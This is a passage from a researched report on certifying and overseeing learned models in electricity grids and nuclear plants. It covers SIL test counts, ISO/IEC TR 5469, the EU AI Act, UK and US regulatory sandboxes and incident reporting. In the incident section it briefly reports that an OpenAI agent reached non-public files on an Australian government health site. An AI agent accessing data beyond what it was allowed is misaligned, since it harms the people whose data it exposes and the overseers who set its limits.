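The NRC also has some experience with learned models in this routine. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group Status Update*, Dennis (2025) pointed companies to two NRC evaluations from the 2000s that he considers relevant to modern uses of AI. Both concern on-line monitoring, in which software uses the readings of other instruments to estimate what each instrument should read. Staff can then concentrate on instruments that deviate from the estimate.

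The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking whether an output is correct. A technician can connect a pressure sensor to an accurate reference gauge on any day. A demand forecast is nearly as easy to check, because the real demand is known the next day. If the control centre had plotted forecast against actual demand each week, it would have spotted the data centres within a few hot days. A model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead takes much longer to check, since a utility may see only a few failures a year. Collecting enough real faults to check a learned relay for wires lying on dry ground may take years. A plant can never check its critical heat flux predictions in operation, because its operators must keep the fuel away from that point, so only laboratory experiments can supply new measurements.

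Instrument errors also tend to be simple. If a pressure sensor reads correctly at five points across its range, an engineer can be fairly confident about the values between them. That confidence doesn't carry over to a learned model. In the benchmark's one-input-at-a-time tests, models that matched the measurements still differed from one another between the measured points. A handful of check points is enough for a sensor, but a network with five inputs needs far more, and one with fifty needs more still.

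An owner who wants to check a model properly also has no accepted method to follow. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, says best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment are still at an early stage. Its summary of the same work lists detecting drift as a barrier and the lack of trusted guidelines or standards as a gap. Instrument technicians, by contrast, work from written procedures and a tolerance for each device.

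NERC does impose this kind of duty for one sort of model. Its standard MOD-033 requires planning coordinators, which study the future needs of the grid, to compare their simulations of the network with its actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. They must also decide beforehand what difference is unacceptable and how they will resolve it. A similar rule for operating forecasts would be easy to write and follow, but it would need a much shorter interval, because the imaginary control centre's forecasts went wrong within a single summer. The rule would help much less with the learned relay, since the company would have very few real faults to check it against.

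## Whether a learned model can be certified

Most checks on a model's accuracy can start only once the model is running. Before then, a plant owner without the staff to test a product thoroughly will usually ask for a certificate from an independent assessor confirming that the product meets a named standard. Many certificates for products that contain a learned model don't require the assessor to look at the model's outputs.

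### What a security certificate covers

When a vendor seeks an ISASecure certificate for a pump controller that contains a learned vibration model, the assessor audits the vendor's development process against IEC 62443-4-1, for example whether its engineers write threat models, review code and act on vulnerability reports. The assessor then evaluates the security functions in IEC 62443-4-2, such as logins, audit records and integrity checks, at the security level the vendor claims, and scans the device for known vulnerabilities.

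Certifying the controller helps protect the model, because it makes the weights harder for an intruder to replace. But certification doesn't require testing the controller on a worn pump, so a controller whose model misses half of all failing bearings can still be certified at any security level from SL 1 to SL 4. A buyer who wants to know how many failing bearings the model misses has to ask the vendor separately for test results.

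Belliardi (2026) is secretary of the IEC committee whose groups maintain both IEC 62443 and IEC 61508. Giving his own opinion in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, he points out that incidents involving learned models may not be reproducible, and that a vendor may have to retrain a whole model where it would once have patched a single component. He considers security standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI more urgent than safety standards, and further behind.

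### Safety integrity levels

A functional safety certificate under IEC 61508 comes closer to addressing whether the product works. It covers a safety function, such as a trip that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water level falls too low. The safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often the function may fail dangerously. The standard measures this as the chance of dangerous failure each time the function is needed, if that is at most about once a year, and as dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use.

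| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A valve maker can estimate such figures by counting how many valves stick. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from mistakes in development. In a draft of the standard's software part, IEC (2025) concedes that engineers generally cannot put a probability on such failures. Under the standard, they can still claim the target figure if they have met all of its requirements. For software, then, the SIL mainly determines how rigorous the development has to be.

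The standard does this by listing techniques and rating each one, at each level, as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or without a recommendation either way. Building fault detection into the program, for example, is recommended at SIL 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, has to write down why and get the assessor to agree.

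### AI in the current edition

The edition of IEC 61508 in force in December 2026 is the second, from 2010. Its list of software architecture techniques has one entry for artificial intelligence, which covers only fault correction, where software detects that part of the system has failed and works out a response. The entry makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1, as *AI at work* (2021) confirms, and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

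A separate part of the standard describes each technique. Its passage on AI, which *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces, is quite favourable. It describes rules that developers derive from the specification and can check against it. That sounds much more like the expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on hand-written rules, than like a neural network.

Engineers disagree about how much of AI the IEC 61508 entry covers. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the standard advises against AI in general at SIL 2 and above, because AI can make it harder to show that software is correct, free of design faults, understandable, predictable and testable. The paper describes the railway, process plant and machinery standards derived from IEC 61508 as equally rigid. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020)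 keeps to the entry's narrower wording on fault correction, but still argues that the development of a learned model cannot directly meet the standard's requirements, because developers build the model from a finite set of examples. It also finds no standard process for controlling risk while engineers train and retrain a model.

The narrower reading fits the text better. A learned model that decides when to cut off the fuel is not correcting a fault in the control system, so the entry does not apply to it. This helps the developer very little, because the rest of the standard still requires evidence at each stage that the software meets its specification, and a large network's weights have no such specification.

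### Thirty thousand tests without a failure

A developer who cannot show that a model was built correctly might try to show by testing that it rarely fails. Say the function must fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which is the threshold for SIL 4. A model that failed exactly that often would pass any single test with probability 0.9999, and would pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability 0.9999ⁿ. The engineers want so many tests that such a model would have only a 5% chance of passing them all by luck:

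*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the limit for SIL 4. The same formula gives 2,995 tests for SIL 3, 299 for SIL 2 and 29 for SIL 1. If exactly one test fails and engineers leave the model unchanged, they need about 47,400 tests in total to support the SIL 4 claim.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* gives 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours as the SIL 4 test requirement for a function in continuous use, which is about 34,000 years for one device or 34 years for a thousand identical devices. Conventional software cannot pass such a test either, but its developers seldom try, because they can rely on the specification and the recommended techniques. Developers of learned models have much less of that evidence, so they have to rely more on testing.

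The arithmetic also depends on several assumptions, and learned models strain most of them.

The tests must be a random sample of the demands that the function will face. Engineers tested the relay model described earlier on 10,000 recorded waveforms. If those had been a random sample and the model had classified all of them correctly, the result would show a failure rate below about 1 in 3,300, well inside the SIL 3 band. But the recordings came from lines that happened to have recorders, and none included a farmer's old welding machine. Because of distribution shift, even a sample that was representative when the engineers drew it may not be representative three years later.

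Each test must also add new information, so repeat runs don't count. Testing 100 slightly altered copies of each waveform adds little, because a model that gets the original right will usually get the copies right too.

Each test needs a known correct answer. For high-impedance faults, that means finding out whether a wire was on the ground. If the records are wrong about one event in 1,000, engineers cannot use them to show that the model is wrong less than once in 10,000.

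Finally, the model must stay the same, because retraining produces a new model and sets the test count back to zero. A model that engineers retrain monthly would need about 360,000 fresh tests a year for the SIL 4 claim. If the engineers instead reuse the same 30,000 tests and adjust the model until it passes, they have in effect trained it on those tests, and a pass no longer measures how it will do on anything else.

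None of this rules out certification at the lower levels. Many safety functions in process plants need only SIL 1 or SIL 2, and 299 realistic tests is a manageable number for a frozen model. But realistic tests are hard to get. A function that acts once a year would take almost three centuries to produce that many, so engineers would have to use simulations or staged faults.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the next edition

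The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed learned models in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A technical report gives information and sets no requirements, so an assessor cannot certify a model against it. The main contribution of TR 5469 is to sort AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can show that it meets functional safety standards.

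| Class | What engineers can do | Plausible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Develop and review it under the existing standards | A two-weight formula |
| II | Close the gap with additional methods that they can identify | A small frozen network with a few inputs |
| III | Not close the gap with any known set of methods | A large language model |

The report also grades how engineers use AI. According to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, the report rates AI inside a safety function as highly critical and AI that only helps to develop the function as less critical. KAN observes that this grading ignores how dangerous the whole system is. A model that stops a small conveyor belt could therefore get the same grade as one that stops a refinery furnace.

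Where existing standards are not enough, the report divides the work into collecting data, deriving a model from it, and running the model, with acceptance criteria for each stage. It covers measures such as detectors that switch to another method, supervising functions that keep a system within safe limits, and using several different models together.

According to the report, engineers have a reasonable chance of showing that a model is complete if they understand the physical relationship between its inputs and outputs, but will find this hard where no scientific theory exists. This favours models that learn a correction to a physics formula, although the critical heat flux tests on rod bundles showed that such hybrids can also do badly in new conditions. The report also notes that a model that keeps learning in service gradually departs from the behaviour that engineers tested.

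The third edition of IEC 61508 would build these classes into the standard itself. The draft of its general part, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, applies to Class I software as it stands. It applies to Class II only together with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III it provides only that the hardware running the software can have a SIL. The draft software part, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, is less clear, because it includes all three classes in its scope without repeating these restrictions. A vendor might cite that wording to argue that a Class III model can earn a SIL. The argument looks weak, since the software part can be used only with the general part.

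In the 2025 draft, the software part's AI requirements only refer to outside guidance. Taken literally, this would remove the old entry that advises against AI for fault correction. The new edition would neither discourage learned models as a group nor explain how to certify one. Its annex on "data driven systems" covers software that engineers configure through parameters, and the annex's headings do not mention training. The requirements on regression testing, which IEC (2026) lists among the revisions, are more useful, because a retrained model needs its earlier tests repeated to see whether the change has broken anything else.

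Voting on the new edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to the catalogue entry from IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the publication date. The railway industry is moving more cautiously. *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment from the European standards body CENELEC, adds guidance on AI to the railway software standard without changing the standard's existing recommendations.

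The specification that Class II depends on, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is unfinished. Belliardi listed all three of its parts (requirements, guidance and examples) as in progress in May 2026. Comments on the draft of the examples had closed in April, according to ISO/IEC. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer developers of Class II models to requirements that are not yet final.

Some safety engineers doubt that more requirements of the usual kind will work. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from a German research project, argues that rules that assign a safety integrity level (SIL) and then prescribe techniques can hardly be adapted to machine learning. It proposes an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence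 in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, takes a similar position. The institution's working group found a gap between how people build AI and what safety standards recommend, and expects engineers to fill it with alternative safety arguments. The group also warns that there is no agreed good practice yet, and that following its advice may not satisfy the law.

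An assurance case would suit a learned model better than a checklist would, because the developer can argue from data quality, test results and conventional safeguards together. But it would be harder to use as a certificate. A buyer can compare two SIL 2 trips at a glance, but would have to read long arguments to compare two assurance cases, and one assessor might accept an argument that another rejects.

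### Nuclear software and commercial parts

The IEC's nuclear standards sort a plant's functions into categories A, B and C by their importance to safety. IEC 60880 applies to software for category A functions, such as tripping the reactor, and IEC 62138 applies to software for categories B and C. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes IEC 60880 as banning AI from the most critical systems. The Canadian, British and American regulators were more open, suggesting that the standard might serve as a starting point. The difference would matter little to a developer today, because neither interpretation provides a way to verify a large network.

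IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023), a technical report on AI applications, proposes a structure for future nuclear AI standards and gives example levels of autonomy based on those for self-driving cars. Until such standards exist, category C is the most realistic category for a learned model, because category C functions matter least to safety and have the lightest software requirements.

American plants can also get equipment into safety systems by buying an ordinary commercial product and proving that it is good enough, a process called commercial-grade dedication. The plant or its contractor identifies the characteristics that matter, such as a relay's closing time, and checks each by testing the item, inspecting it during manufacture, surveying the supplier or reviewing its performance record. For a digital device, the plant must also find out whether the supplier developed the software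 carefully, which it cannot do on a test bench.

Since 2022, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.250 has allowed a plant, under certain conditions, to use a SIL certificate from an accredited body as evidence of software's dependability instead of surveying the supplier itself. This gives IEC 61508 considerable influence in American nuclear plants, though no NRC regulation requires it. A learned model without a SIL certificate cannot use this option.

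Products that combine certified and learned functions could cause confusion. For example, the manufacturer of a pressure transmitter with a SIL 3 certificate might later add a learned feature that predicts when the sensor will need replacing. The certificate may cover only the pressure measurement. The plant's engineers would have to establish that the new feature cannot disturb the measurement, and deal separately with common-cause failure. In 2023, the *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* found that American plants were using AI only outside safety-related systems, so few people can have dealt with such a case in practice.

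### The European route

European law is making some of these voluntary standards a condition of sale in practice. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to design them securely and fix weaknesses after sale. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses since September 11, 2026, and the main duties start on December 11, 2027.

CENELEC's draft amendment *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) would adapt IEC 62443-4-2 to the act. Once the European Commission cites the amended standard, regulators will presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft adds a full evaluation method, so different assessors should reach more similar verdicts, and drops the separate chapters for software applications, embedded devices, host devices and network devices. It keeps the seven foundational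 requirements, none of which concerns the accuracy of a model. The consultation closed in June 2026, and IEC lists August 8, 2027 as the planned publication date, which would leave manufacturers about four months before the main duties apply.

The EU's AI Act does address accuracy. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure could endanger people or property. One example in the act's preamble is a system that monitors water pressure. A learned relay that disconnects fallen live wires would very probably qualify. A day-ahead demand forecast probably would not, since its errors affect people only through many later decisions. A component used only for cyber security does not count as a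 safety component.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, design for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security. The provider must also state the accuracy in the instructions and keep monitoring the system after sale. These duties cover much of what IEC 62443 leaves out, but for critical infrastructure the act lets providers assess their own systems. The accuracy declared for a learned relay may therefore have had no independent check. ISASecure certification of a pump controller does involve an independent assessor, but that assessor does not check the model's accuracy.

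The act also requires a new assessment when retraining substantially modifies a system, unless the provider planned and documented the change in the original assessment. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work in much the same way.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators negotiated a postponement. The member states' representatives confirmed the compromise text on May 13, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). The compromise moves the start for critical infrastructure to December 2, 2027, nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. Systems already on the market by then come under the AI Act's high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly, and a utility and a regulator could easily disagree about whether retraining is such a change.

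From January 20, 2027, the EU's machinery regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A manufacturer that freezes its model before sale could argue that this requirement doesn't apply because the behaviour no longer evolves.

### A small model behind a conventional safeguard

The most practical way to use a learned model in a certified system today is to keep the model outside the safety function. In the earlier boiler example, where a learned controller sits behind a conventional flow limiter, the plant could add a conventional trip that cuts off the fuel if the water level falls too low. An assessor can certify the trip at SIL 2 under the current edition of IEC 61508 without examining the learned model's weights. Plants already treat ordinary controllers this way when they don't rely on them for safety. The first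 part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 will explicitly cover conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*.

The trip's certificate does not guarantee that the boiler stays as safe as it was. Suppose the trip fails once in 200 demands. With the old controller, the water ran low once in ten years, so a dangerous event would happen about once in 2,000 years. If the learned controller lets the water run low every year, a dangerous event would happen about once in 200 years, ten times as often, even though the certificate is still valid. IEC 61508 partly guards against this by requiring an owner to have data supporting the failure rate claimed for a controller outside the safety function, and by not allowing a claim better than about one dangerous failure in 11 years. For a new learned controller, such data would have to come from a long trial, with the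 old controller ready to take over.

The case for certifying a model inside the safety function depends on keeping the model small. A frozen model that takes input from two sensors, each with 1,000 possible readings, has a million possible input combinations. A computer can calculate every output in advance and store them in a table, and a reviewer can check properties across the whole table, for example that a rise in pressure never turns a trip into a decision to keep running. Researchers have proved such properties mathematically for somewhat larger networks, including aircraft collision-avoidance networks with a few hundred units. An assessor could reasonably treat a model of this kind as Class I, or at worst as an easy case in Class II.

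This argument is sound, but it applies to few of the tasks people want learned models for. When a decision needs only two sensors, an engineer can usually write a conventional rule for it. Learning is most useful for problems such as recognising a live wire on dry ground, where the model may take in hundreds of current readings at once and no one can write down the correct answer for every pattern.

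No supplier appears to have announced a SIL certificate that covers a learned model's own decisions in a power grid, a process plant or a nuclear station. Yokogawa's learned controller at the JSR plant was not a safety function. A supplier can truthfully advertise a system as "SIL 2 certified" when the certificate covers only the conventional trip beside the model. Buyers can check whether the certificate's list of safety functions and software versions includes the model and identifies its weights.

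## What trial reviews, inventories and incidents show

An owner who cannot buy a certified machine learning model can still ask a regulator to accept an uncertified one based on the owner's own evidence. Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States have practised this kind of review on mock licence applications.

### Weld images and waste in Britain

Britain held its first trial review, or "regulatory sandbox", of AI in the nuclear sector in 2023. ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023) names two test cases, a robot working in a glove box and the use of AI to support claims that a structure is sound. Participants wrote a mock safety, security and environment case, according to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*. In their concluding report, quoted in World Nuclear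 News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, the regulators found "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI.

The second exercise, the seven-month project that ended in March 2026, went into more detail because nuclear companies brought applications they were already considering. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station proposed a model for inspecting welds, while Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites, proposed models for handling waste.

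| Application | The model's task | Target | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Sort radiographs (images like medical X-rays) into cleared and defective | Find 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews every image with a serious defect and samples the rest |
| Waste sludge | Estimate from video how runny the sludge is and advise how far to fill a container | Judge at least two drops in every three correctly | Qualified staff decide |
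| Waste sorting | Pick out particular items by sight | Put no waste in the wrong category | A conventional gamma detector checks the items the model picks out |

The weld target is the industry's current standard. Under the formula for failure-free tests, a model can meet it by finding 29 serious defects in a row. If a project had 50 seriously defective welds among 10,000, a model that just met the target would clear about five of them. A radiographer who re-examined 5% of the cleared images would have about a 23% chance of seeing any of the five. Human inspectors working to the same standard might miss as many, but a model may miss the same kind of defect every time, which several inspectors are unlikely to do.

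The companies had trained and tested the weld models only on images of defects, so the tests could not measure how often a model would flag a sound weld. If a model flagged 5% of the sound welds in the hypothetical project, the radiographer would have almost 500 false alarms to review along with the 45 real defects.

The sorting proposal has a similar weakness. Staff now sort the waste by hand and check it with gamma detectors, and they have put nothing in the wrong category. The model detects about 80% of the items it should. In the design ONR describes, the gamma detector verifies items that the model has identified, so it would catch a wrong pick but might never check an item the model missed. The nuclear regulators' usual remedy is a conventional safeguard around the model, which would work here only if the detector also checked what the model left behind.

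The developers had no training data yet for the sludge model. They expected to make some on a test rig by dropping materials of known stiffness. Real sludge may look different on camera, so there could be a distribution shift as soon as the model is deployed.

Sellafield says the sludge model could save £100 million to £500 million, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million. These possible savings help explain why companies are interested in models that still need so much work.

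### What the British reviewers asked for

The participants organised the mock assurance cases around three claims: that the system's requirements are good enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will keep meeting them.

The first claim caused trouble because engineers cannot always define a learned model's behaviour in advance. ONR points out that a risk assessment lacks a clear reference point when the requirements are incomplete. The requirements should also set the balance between false alarms and missed defects. Otherwise, the developers will in effect set it when they tune the model.

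For the second claim, reviewers wanted evidence about the data, the tests and the tools. This evidence is harder to provide for welds because good manufacturing leaves few real defects to learn from. ONR suggests that developers decide early whether synthetic images or data from other uses would be appropriate. A model can do well on synthetic defects because it has learned how the simulation draws them, so tests on real defects would still matter.

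For the third claim, reviewers expected monitoring for shifts in the data and a way to judge which changes call for new validation. They thought not every change requires repeating the full validation. But the project did not produce a rule for deciding which changes do, and monthly retraining raises the same question under the CIP standards.

Many of the requests concerned people and contracts. ONR expects a site owner to have enough expertise to challenge a supplier's model, and finds this expertise scarce in the nuclear industry. Suppliers may also resist handing over evidence to protect their intellectual property. An owner who moves a model to a different use has to reassess it, though some general lessons carry over.

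ONR also suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as operators learn how the model performs. This would work for waste sorting if staff rechecked everything for a few months, since they would see both kinds of error. It would work less well for weld inspection if radiographers checked only a sample of the cleared images from the start, since they might find few misses just because they had checked few images.

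The reviewers found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with British regulation. This supports the view that goal-setting rules leave room for learned models, but it is weak evidence that regulators would approve any of the models. The project covered only frozen, single-task models, and in some of the proposed uses other steps in the work limited the damage a model could do. The project's stated aim was to speed up the use of AI, and the companies that proposed the models took part in the discussions. A separate regulatory team would decide on a real application.

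The project also did not settle what evidence would be enough in general, so each application will probably have to define its own for now. Research that ONR commissioned, published in April 2026, found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. ONR now sees signs that careful system design could support an adequate case for some applications. It plans to review progress with the companies in early 2027.

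### The NRC's mock application

The American exercise covered a single system and was closer to a licence review. Argonne National Laboratory wrote a mock safety application, and Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it for the NRC (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What would review of an AI application look like?*).

The system monitors equipment that purifies liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as a coolant. One component is a cold trap, where cooling makes impurities separate out so that the trap can hold them. Argonne has a test facility with such a system. Its software works in three steps:

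1. Engineers fit a physics-based model of the equipment to past readings and estimate the uncertainty of the sensors and the model.
2. The software compares the model's predictions with live readings and treats a large difference as a symptom.
3. It combines the symptoms with prior probabilities, which are estimates of how likely each fault was beforehand, and ranks the possible faults.

Sandia's evaluators wanted to know how Argonne had chosen the prior probabilities and the threshold for reporting a fault, because both can affect whether the software reports one. Suppose, for illustration, that a symptom appears in 90% of cases when the cold trap is blocked and in 5% when it is healthy. If engineers assume that the trap is blocked 1% of the time, the symptom raises the probability of a blockage to about 15%. If they assume 10%, it raises the probability to about 67%. With a threshold of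 50%, the software would report a fault only in the second case, although the sensor readings are identical.

The evaluators also asked how the engineers had split their data between training and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened when a faulty sensor was removed. They wanted to know how staff would decide that the system needed recalibration and how its output would fit into existing maintenance procedures.

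An evaluator could first use a readiness checklist that Sandia proposed, which grades an application from 1 to 4 on performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability. An application gets the lowest grade for transparency if the model is a black box and the highest if users have an accurate idea of how it works. Dennis said at the same workshop that applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete. The checklist would help with that, but it does not specify how accurate the model has to be.

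Vilim and colleagues list that question as future work. They argue that the required accuracy should follow from the model's effect on the safety of the whole system, and that the most accurate model may not make the safest system. The argument is sound, but it relies heavily on the plant's safety analysis. A monitor that misses 10% of blockages may be acceptable if technicians inspect the trap every week and unacceptable if the plant uses the monitor to justify inspecting it once a year.

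The exercise was also a fairly easy test. Most of the system's structure came from physics, so the evaluators could ask how Argonne had verified that part, which they could not have done for a neural network with a million weights. The mock application therefore gives little guidance on reviewing a learned relay or a network that recognises faults directly from sensor patterns.

The NRC intends the final report on the exercise to offer evaluation options for various uses. Its engineers are also working on a framework for machine learning that monitors passive components, such as pipes, which do their job without moving. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) describes this work and a related proposal to match scrutiny to risk, based on how much the component matters to safety, whether the software describes, diagnoses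 or predicts, what a wrong action would do, and how proven the method is.

### Monitors and assistants in American reactors

Plants already use monitoring software on ordinary equipment without waiting for this framework. At the May 2026 meeting that Iyengar introduced, Curtiss-Wright, a supplier, described a bearing running about 20 degrees Fahrenheit hotter than usual. The control system showed an oil pump as running, but the pump had tripped without raising an alarm. After the monitoring staff alerted the plant, operators started a second pump and the temperature fell.

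Another supplier, Metroscope, described a plant that was losing about 6 MW. Metroscope's software identified three drain valves that had stayed open after start-up, and operators recovered the power by closing a valve. The company combines a physics-based model for diagnosis with machine-learning models that flag anomalies, and says more than 80 plants worldwide use its technology.

These cases show that monitoring software can find faults that alarms miss, but not how often it fails to find them. The suppliers chose the examples and had little reason to include missed faults. Curtiss-Wright did list its difficulties, including poor communication, lack of follow-up and too little knowledge of what the plant was doing at the time. A better model would not solve these problems, because they concern how people use the software.

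Language-model assistants have also spread quickly. In August, Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for the whole US fleet. Three industry bodies chose the company through a competition, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), and helped to develop and validate the tool. One part of NIVA answers questions using regulatory guides, standards and technical reports, and another draws on the industry's operating experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Nuclear Engineering International reports a six-month pilot, with early users including Constellation Energy and its 21 reactors.

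IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that the fleet's AI assistants are not used in plant operations. Other evidence fits this. *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that PG&E bought a tool for its Diablo Canyon plant in California to search millions of pages of NRC records. A PG&E director said the company "started off a little bit boring by creating a search tool", according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Annual Conference session focuses on AI*. Idaho National Laboratory finds that many nuclear applications of AI involve equipment that is not safety-related.

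A document assistant can still affect a plant indirectly. If an engineer asks which tests a pump needs after maintenance and the assistant leaves one out, the pump could return to service untested. The engineer is supposed to check the source, but the tool is attractive because it saves the time needed to do so. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, marked every screenshot he showed the NRC as unverified output. This warning is sensible, but it is harder to follow on a night shift than in a presentation.

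Some vendors also want to use AI in the paperwork that controls plant changes. The NRC's September 2025 workshop included a talk by the company Nuclearn on how AI is transforming work under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that sets out when a plant may make a change without NRC approval. If an assistant drafts these evaluations, its mistakes could affect whether the NRC reviews a change beforehand, even though the assistant doesn't control any plant equipment.

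### New York's inventory

Outside nuclear power, regulators often don't know what AI their utilities are using. On September 17, 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every use of AI in their operations by November 16. For each system, the utility must describe its purpose and how much human oversight it has. A second filing covers governance, including how the utility tests systems before use, overrides them and verifies their output (Ampyx Cyber, *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, 2026).

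Under the order, the commission will judge the governance practices against the utilities' existing legal duty to provide safe and reliable service. The order creates no technical standard for learned models. Supporters of the present framework favour this kind of goal-setting rule. Unlike the CIP standards, it could cover a bad forecast that no attacker caused.

*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses of AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that regulators also see new risks to critical infrastructure. By early December the commission did not appear to have published any summary of the filings, so it is too soon to tell how many of the systems advise a person and how many act on their own.

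The inventory has limits even if every utility answers fully. Some utilities may omit a learned feature because they don't know a vendor has added it to an older product. Utilities must describe uses and controls, but not past failures. A list also goes out of date when a model or its permissions change. A member of the commission's staff called the order "step zero" and planned to propose updates as new uses emerged. The commission's chair spoke of reports every six months, but the order requires only the two filings.

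Arizona is moving more slowly. One of its commissioners opened an inquiry in March 2026, and the commission scheduled an October workshop with four utilities and the Electric Power Research Institute. Neither state would learn much through its process about the smaller cooperatives that fall outside it, which can also adopt AI quickly. Stewart and colleagues describe one, Dairyland Power Cooperative, which built its own generative AI platform and offers it to other rural cooperatives. Its field inspectors can use the platform through augmented-reality glasses.

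### The incident record

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a learned model in grid or plant operations causing a serious failure or being compromised by an attacker. People who warn about such failures have mostly used invented examples, such as the security agencies' generator company and the bright-line group's Jim.

Learned models make ordinary errors in service, and some may have contributed to known events without anyone recording it. PJM's underestimate of demand in the cold spell of December 2022 is a possible case, though the size of the error does not show whether a learned model caused it.

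Two other kinds of incident are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, attackers use AI tools against a utility. The learned model belongs to the attacker, so the incident is not evidence of how models in the plant behave. The second kind happens in other sectors. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government health statistics site, and Ampyx Cyber notes that the developer took about eight weeks to become aware of it.

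### Why a wrong output may go unreported

The lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring because the reporting rules are unlikely to reveal them. On the grid, the cyber security reporting standard is CIP-008, which covers high- and medium-impact BES Cyber Systems. It applies to malicious or suspicious events that compromise or disrupt those systems and their defences, or attempt to. A company must report a successful compromise within an hour of identifying it, and an attempt by the end of the next day. The standard does not require a company to report a forecast that is wrong because data centres have opened, since that error is neither malicious nor suspicious.

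Another NERC standard, EOP-004, requires companies to report events such as a large loss of customer demand or a public appeal to save power, whatever the cause. But a learned model will appear in the report only if someone has traced the event to it.

Nuclear plants must notify the NRC of listed events and conditions, such as a reactor trip or the loss of a safety function, and submit written reports on many of them. A separate rule covers cyber attacks. Plants also record lesser problems in an internal corrective action programme, which NRC inspectors can read but the public generally cannot.

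The same errors can therefore lead to very different records:

| Event | Required report | Would it mention the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is 3,000 MW low, but dispatchers buy enough power from neighbours | None under CIP-008 or EOP-004 | No report |
| The forecast is 3,000 MW low, and the utility cuts off 500 MW of customers | EOP-004 | Only if the company blames the forecast |
| Staff find that an intruder has altered the weights on a server inside a high-impact perimeter | CIP-008 | Probably |
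| An intruder alters the weights on an office server | None under CIP-008 | No report |
| A model misses a worn pump bearing, and a technician hears the noise in time | Usually only the nuclear plant's internal record | Perhaps, but the public would not see it |
| A model misses a worn pump bearing, and the pump's failure trips the reactor | NRC event report | Only if the investigation looks beyond the bearing |

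When a model only gives advice, its role in an incident is harder to see, because an investigator may record a dispatcher's decision to follow bad advice as human error. Investigators also need the model's version and inputs from the time of the event, but one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done.

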